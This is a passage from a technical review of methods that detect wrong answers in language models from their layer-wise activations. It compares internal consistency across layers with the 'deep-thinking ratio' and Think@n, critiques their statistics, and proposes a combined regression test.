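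The most informative layer also depends on the task. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, had a separate model read each answer together with its source document, then looked for the layer whose attention to the source best distinguished faithful answers from unfaithful ones. In Llama-3-8B, this was layer 26 of 32 for question answering but layer 5 for summaries. Weights learned on one kind of task may therefore fail on another, even though Xie and colleagues' weights transferred well between true-or-false tasks.

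#### English and other languages

For English, some evidence also favours the last layer. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to multiple-choice questions in many languages. They measured how well the probability each layer gave to the model's final answer matched the accuracy of those answers. In English, calibration improved with depth and was best at the last layer, while in nearly all other languages it was best somewhat earlier. Llama 3's calibration error at the last layer was 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% in the other languages. Xie and colleagues' questions are all in English, so this study gives no reason to expect the middle layers to be better calibrated on them, though those layers could still help with ranking.

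Zhou and colleagues also used labelled examples to identify all the layers that were better calibrated than the final one, then averaged those layers' predictions. Across 15 languages, this raised Llama 3's AUROC from 0.64 to 0.74. In Aya, a model built for many languages, AUROC barely changed (0.683 to 0.686), but calibration error fell from 24.4% to 13.1%.

They repeated the analysis on mathematics problems with written reasoning. In Bengali, calibration error fell from 66.0% at the last layer to 1.6% at layer 23 when they measured confidence by the margin between the top two tokens. But Llama 3 solved only 18% of the Bengali problems, and a layer that assigns low confidence to every answer will look well calibrated when most answers are wrong. In a stricter test, they used separate validation questions to choose one layer for all languages. The average calibration error fell from about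 35% to 24%, but rose from 14.8% to 17.6% for English.

#### Readers for reasoning steps

Chen, Hu and Hong (2025) describe the trained method closest to Xie and colleagues' setting in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They trained a probe on each attention head to distinguish right reasoning steps from wrong ones, and combined the outputs of the best heads, which were mostly in the middle layers, into a single classifier. The model generates several versions of the next step, and the method keeps the one with the best combination of classifier score and probability. GPT-4o wrote the wrong steps in the training data, so the probes may have learned to recognise its style as well as its errors.

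Over five benchmarks, this method beat plain self-consistency by an average of 0.6 points for Llama-2-7B, 1.5 for Llama-2-13B and 0.9 for Llama-2-70B. The gain was also 0.9 points for a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The comparison with Xie and colleagues is rough because the tasks differ, but these gains are no larger than those from internal consistency with ordinary rationales, which needs no training, while the classifier needed thousands of labelled steps.

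On short answers, Chen and colleagues also compared their classifier with one trained only on the last layer. For Llama-2-13B, their classifier raised the AUROC from the last-layer classifier's 0.868 to 0.934 on WikiQA, but only from 0.885 to 0.891 on CommonsenseQA. On a set of science questions, the probability the model gave to its answer, which requires no training, had an AUROC of 0.949, higher than either classifier's.

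Because of results like this, *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) argues that a strong hidden-state detector does not by itself show that hidden states add information. Researchers need to check whether the detector outperforms several output-based signals combined. Xie and colleagues compared internal consistency with one output-based signal, the probability margin, and internal consistency did better only for ordinary rationales.

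### Errors that every layer shares

Internal consistency depends only on whether the other layers agree with the last one. If "True" and "False" were swapped in every layer, a right answer would become wrong, or the reverse, but the score would stay the same. Any link between consistency and correctness must therefore come from how models tend to make mistakes. The link holds as long as, when the final answer is wrong, some layers usually favor the other answer or neither.

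Some mistakes produce no disagreement between layers. If a model has learned a common misconception, every layer that favours an answer may favour the false one. A faulty rationale that ends with "Polly is amenable" may also score as high as a sound one if all the layers that use this sentence favour the answer it implies. If all 40 rationales end in the same wrong answer, no positive weights can change the result. If 30 do, the other ten would need an average score more than three times as high to outweigh them.

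The weights can favour the wrong answer. In Deng's experiments, late layers often corrected a mistake that the middle layers had favoured. A corrected answer has low internal consistency, while an answer that was wrong from the start has high consistency. A later measure, the deep-thinking ratio, is based on the idea that settling in the late layers is a sign of useful computation.

Agreement between samples, like agreement between layers, can be high when the answer is wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that agreement between samples correlated with correctness in all twelve settings tested, but the correlation never exceeded 0.6. In one comparison, GPT-4.1's majority answer was wrong in 48% of the cases where at least 80% of its samples agreed. Weighting a vote by internal consistency combines the two kinds of agreement, which can help only if they fail on different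 questions.

A trained detector has a better chance in principle, because it can learn from labels that a model often gets a certain kind of question wrong even when it is confident. But *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that all four types of detector it compared, including trained ones, did much worse on errors that a model repeats from sample to sample. Bhatnagar and colleagues say their detector cannot catch mistakes that come from false training data or faulty logic.

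As a remedy, *Too Consistent to Detect* proposes reading the hidden states of a second model as it processes the answer, which works only if the second model doesn't share the mistake. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) recommends comparing answers based on false knowledge with external evidence as the most direct check. In the Polly question, that evidence is the seventeen rules in the prompt. A program that checked each step of the faulty rationale against these rules would find that none of them makes a jompus an impus, even if all the layers agree on "True".

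## Late convergence as a sign of useful computation

Xie and colleagues found more disagreement between layers when the answer was wrong. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with this. Responses are more often right when more of their tokens have predictions that settle only in the last few layers. The paper treats late settling as a sign of effort, because a prediction that keeps changing until near the end makes more use of the model's depth than one that stops changing early.

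### The deep-thinking ratio

The measure covers every token of a response, not just the answer. For the token at position $t$, the logit lens gives a distribution $p_t^\ell$ over the whole vocabulary after each layer $\ell$. Chen and colleagues compare it with the last layer's distribution $p_t^L$ using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$D_{t,\ell}=H\Big(\frac{p_t^L+p_t^\ell}{2}\Big)-\frac12H(p_t^L)-\frac12H(p_t^\ell),$$

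where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. In bits, the divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common. The settling depth is the first layer at which the running minimum of the divergence is 0.5 or less:

$$c_t=\min\Big\{\ell:\ \min_{j\le\ell}D_{t,j}\le0.5\Big\}.$$

The deep-thinking ratio (DTR) is the share of a response's $T$ tokens that settle in about the last 15% of layers:

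$$\mathrm{DTR}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[c_t\ge\lceil0.85\,L\rceil\big].$$

In a 36-layer model, $0.85\times36=30.6$, so a token counts if it settles at layer 31 or later. (The paper's pseudocode has $1-0.85$ in place of 0.85, which would put the boundary at layer 6. The ratios it prints for two responses, 13.9% and 19.0%, seem far too low for that.)

The threshold of 0.5 is loose. Suppose the last layer is certain of "False" and an earlier layer gives it probability $q$. The divergence is then

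$$D=1-\tfrac12(1+q)\log_2(1+q)+\tfrac12\,q\log_2q,$$

which falls to 0.5 when $q$ reaches about 0.29. (The researchers don't state the unit, but they also tried a threshold of 0.75, which only makes sense in bits. With natural logarithms, the divergence never exceeds 0.69.) A layer that gives "False" 30% and "True" 70% therefore counts as settled on "False", although its latent prediction is "True".

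Chen and colleagues use the running minimum of the divergence to make the definition of settling strict, but this has no effect, because the running minimum first reaches 0.5 at the same layer as the divergence itself. The measure therefore misses any later change. If layer 20 favours "False", layers 24 to 30 favour "True" and the last layers return to "False", the token counts as settled at layer 20. The measure can also count a harmful override as deep thinking. If the late layers replace a correct "False" with "True", the earlier layers are far from the final distribution until the switch, so the token counts as settling late.

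The ICML conference website's summary of *Think Deep, Not Just Long* for general readers describes difficult words as those the model keeps revising up to the top layer. But a token can also settle late without revision if the earlier layers had no clear prediction to revise.

### Correlation with accuracy

The researchers tested eight variants of reasoning models. Six were OpenAI's GPT-OSS models with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, each at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The others were a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. The questions came from GPQA-Diamond and three mathematics competitions: AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. Each model answered every question 25 times. For each model and benchmark, the researchers sorted the responses by DTR, divided them into five equal groups, and correlated DTR with accuracy across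 the groups.

The average correlation for DTR is 0.687 according to the text, although the 32 printed values average 0.683. The average was −0.594 for length and 0.605 for self-certainty, which measures how far the model's output distributions are from giving every token the same probability. Two DTR correlations were negative, both on AIME 2024: −0.657 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking and −0.192 for GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort. DTR had a higher correlation than self-certainty in 20 of the 32 combinations, but in only three of the eight on GPQA-Diamond.

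A correlation over five groups is a poor measure of effect size. If accuracy rose from 58% to 62% in even steps across evenly spaced groups, the correlation would be 1, but DTR would hardly help identify correct answers. Five unrelated points would also have a correlation beyond ±0.88 about one time in twenty, and only 12 of the 32 values exceed that. Still, 30 of the 32 values are positive, so a real association is likely, even though the same questions recur across models.

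The groups also mix different questions, so the correlation could arise because easy questions score higher than hard ones. The same could explain the gap in internal consistency between right and wrong answers.

The result also depends on the distance measure. For GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, replacing Jensen–Shannon divergence with Kullback–Leibler divergence changed the correlation with accuracy from 0.869 to −0.698 on AIME 2025 and from 0.895 to 0.409 on HMMT. Chen and colleagues suggest that Kullback–Leibler divergence is numerically unstable. But keeping the threshold at 0.5 also made the test stricter. When the last layer is certain of a token, an earlier layer must give that token a probability of at least 61% if the divergence is measured in nats, or 71% if in bits, instead of 29%. In a separate test of GPT-OSS-20B on GPQA-Diamond, lowering the original threshold to 0.25, which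 raises the required probability to about 58%, also weakened the trend. The association with accuracy may therefore hold only when the definition of settling is loose.

### Length and repetition

Because DTR is an average, a response with a lot of routine text has a low ratio even if it contains many deep-thinking tokens. Chen and colleagues print two responses by GPT-OSS-120B to a geometry question from AIME 2025. The correct one has 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%. The wrong one has 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%, and ends with a guess of 207 (the answer is 293). The correct response therefore contains about 710 deep-thinking tokens, and the wrong one about 3,850. If each such token represents effort, the wrong response took over five times as much effort as the correct one.

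Shorter responses were more often right in 29 of the 32 combinations. The three exceptions all come from GPT-OSS-120B at low effort. Without that variant, the average correlation with accuracy is 0.67 for DTR and 0.75 for shortness, so preferring short responses would have done at least as well as DTR by this measure.

Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, show how much response length can distort such measurements. They tracked the hidden state at a fixed layer from token to token and measured how directly it moved from start to end. Harder problems seemed to produce less direct paths, but they also produced longer responses, and longer paths are less direct for mechanical reasons. After the researchers corrected for length, harder problems had more direct paths in all three domains they studied. DTR is a different measure,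 but it needs the same kind of correction before it can count as more than a sign of length.

Repetition could link response length, DTR and wrong answers. In one response by GPT-OSS-120B, the number 13 settled in earlier layers once the model had written it. If this is typical, a model that repeats itself will produce many tokens that settle early. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the responses it examined looped endlessly and used up the token limit without improving accuracy. DTR may partly be detecting such loops, which would be useful but would reveal little about how the model reaches its correct answers.

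DTR is also unsuitable for comparing different settings of a model. At higher reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-120B had a lower DTR but higher accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model then spreads its computation over more tokens. Internal consistency has a similar limitation, since writing a rationale lowers it even when accuracy rises.

### Selecting responses after 50 tokens

Think@n uses DTR to decide which responses a model should finish. The model starts 48 responses to a question and stops each after 50 tokens. The method computes DTR for these short beginnings, discards the lower half, lets the model complete the other 24 responses and takes their most common answer. Accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

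| Model and benchmark | Vote over all 48 | Half with highest self-certainty | Think@n |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (medium), AIME 2025 | 92.7 | 87.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (medium), AIME 2024 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 93.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (medium), HMMT 2025 | 80.0 | 78.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (medium), GPQA-Diamond | 73.8 | 76.0 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
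| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, HMMT 2025 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, GPQA-Diamond | 67.8 | 68.2 | 69.7 |

Think@n was never less accurate than the full vote and used 48% to 50% fewer tokens. But discarding any half of the responses after 50 tokens would save about as many tokens, and Chen and colleagues' table does not include the natural baseline, a vote over a random 24 responses. Selecting by self-certainty uses about as many tokens as Think@n, which did better in seven of the eight combinations.

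These results provide better evidence than the correlations do that DTR can distinguish between responses to the same question, because the method compares only such responses. Length doesn't explain the results. Based on the token counts for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, the 24 selected responses averaged 6,425 tokens, compared with 6,408 for all 48.

The gains over the full vote average only 1.5 points. AIME has 30 questions a year, so one question is worth 3.3 points. The researchers also chose the 50-token prefix after trying six options on AIME 2025, where it did best. Prefixes of 100 to 2,000 tokens scored 92.0% to 92.7%, and whole responses scored 94.0%. The full vote scored 90.0% in that test but 92.7% in the main comparison, although the model and token counts were the same.

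It is also unclear why 50 tokens should be enough. At a ratio of 15%, they contain seven or eight deep-thinking tokens, so a difference of one or two can determine whether the model finishes a response. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) predicted correctness from how hidden states change between reasoning steps. It reached an average AUROC of 0.83 with late steps but only 0.63 with early ones, slightly below the 0.65 from counting the steps. *Token Budget Saturation* used a probe to predict whether the reasoning would get stuck in a loop and found a signal after 50 tokens, but the signal was too weak for practical use.

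### Late settling in other models

The share of tokens that settle late depends heavily on the definition. In *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026) kept the threshold of 0.5 and the boundary at 85% of the layers, but required a token to stay close to the final distribution in all later layers. Their rule therefore catches tokens that come close early but then move away, which Chen and colleagues' definition misses. By this rule, 46% to 76% of tokens settled late in three models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, which Yauw and colleagues consider too many for the measure to be informative on its own. The stricter rule can only raise the count, but their models and tasks also differed, so it may not explain the whole increase.

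Most of their late-settling tokens were spaces, punctuation and function words such as "the". In the response that Chen and colleagues illustrate, however, function words often settled early, while results after an equals sign settled late. Both findings can hold because function words are so common that they can make up most of the late tokens even if only a minority of function words settle late.

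*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) used a different rule, under which a token settles when its top prediction stops changing from layer to layer. The share of tokens settling in the last quarter of layers ranged from 33% in the base model Llama 3.1 8B to 85% in GPT-OSS-20B. Late settling is therefore normal in some models. Llama's low figure may partly reflect repetition, since one of its 2,048-token runs contained only 45 distinct tokens.

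Some evidence suggests that late layers do useful work during reasoning. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that features more active in responses with written reasoning than in direct answers were strongest in about the last quarter of layers, where hidden-state vectors were also longest. Suppressing the tokens with the longest vectors in these layers reduced accuracy more than suppressing random tokens. This shows that the model needs those states, but not that it reasons better when its predictions for more tokens settle in late layers. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* found that the correct answer's probability often rises sharply near the last layers, especially in a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

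*When Shallow Wins* (2026) measures depth differently from DTR, though its title suggests an opposing result. Its score combines three properties of the layers' activations, with 40% of the weight on the share of layers with above-median activation. That share is about one half whatever the model does, so the score is not a good test of DTR.

### How both findings can be true

DTR and internal consistency measure different things, and the experiments behind them have little in common:

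| | Internal consistency | Deep-thinking ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens measured | The answer token | Every token in the response |
| What each layer is compared on | The choice between "True" and "False" | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary |
| Models | Base models from 2023 | Models trained to reason at length |
| Questions | Mostly short logic and coin-tracking problems | Competition mathematics and graduate-level science |
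| Scores of right answers | More agreement between layers | More tokens that settle late |

The answer token hardly affects DTR. In the correct geometry response, one token settling late instead of early would change the ratio by 1/3,725, or about 0.03 percentage points. A response can therefore have both a high DTR and high internal consistency. Many tokens may settle late while the model works out intermediate results. Once it has written the conclusion, it only has to copy it, so the layers may agree early. The number 13 settles earlier after its first appearance, which fits this account. In a poor response, the model might repeat itself for thousands of tokens that settle early, then give an answer that its reasoning doesn't support, while the layers disagree.

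The two interpretations conflict at the answer token. If "False" first appears at layer 28 of 32 and the earlier layers are uninformative, the expected internal consistency is $1-27/64=0.58$, compared with $1-9/64=0.86$ if it first appears at layer 10. Xie and colleagues' results suggest trusting the early answer more, whereas the late answer would deserve more trust if late settling were a good sign at every token. We can't tell which interpretation is right at the answer token from an average over thousands of other tokens.

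Even there, a token can settle late by Chen and colleagues' definition and still have high internal consistency, because internal consistency ignores how little probability a layer assigns to the two options combined.

### Testing both measures on the same rationales

A direct comparison requires long reasoning that ends in one of two answers. In SATBench, one of the benchmarks that Gjølbye and colleagues used, models decide whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. Their sample of 500 problems is split about evenly between "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable", as the median threshold for internal consistency requires. They also published responses from reasoning-trained models and matched models without that training. Their archive stores hidden states from only five layers, so researchers would have to rerun the models on these texts and record every layer.

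For response $i$ to question $q$, they would compute internal consistency (IC) at the answer token and DTR over the rationale without the answer. They could then fit

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct}_{qi})}{1-P(\text{correct}_{qi})}=\alpha_q+\beta_1\,\mathrm{IC}_{qi}+\beta_2\,\mathrm{DTR}_{qi}+\beta_3\log T_{qi},$$

where $\alpha_q$ absorbs the difficulty of each question and the last term accounts for length. Only questions with both right and wrong responses help to estimate the other coefficients. Five responses per question, the usual number in the archive, would leave few of these, so 40 would be better. A measure of repetition and the probability margin at the answer token should go into the model too, since both are cheaper to obtain than readings from every layer.

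If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are both positive, early agreement on the answer and late settling in the rationale are both good signs, and a combined score should outperform either one alone. If $\beta_2$ vanishes once the regression controls for length and repetition, DTR was mainly detecting rambling. If $\beta_1$ is positive only in the models without reasoning training, Xie and colleagues' result does not carry over to newer systems.

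To test the conflict at the answer token, researchers would replace DTR with the settling depth of that token, computed both by Chen and colleagues' definition and by the stricter one. With 300 questions that have both right and wrong responses, the share of pairs in which the right answer settles later would have a standard error of at most

$$\sqrt{0.25/300}=0.029,$$

or 2.9 points. A share of 60% would then be clear evidence that late settling is a good sign even for the answer, and a share of 40% clear evidence that it is a warning.
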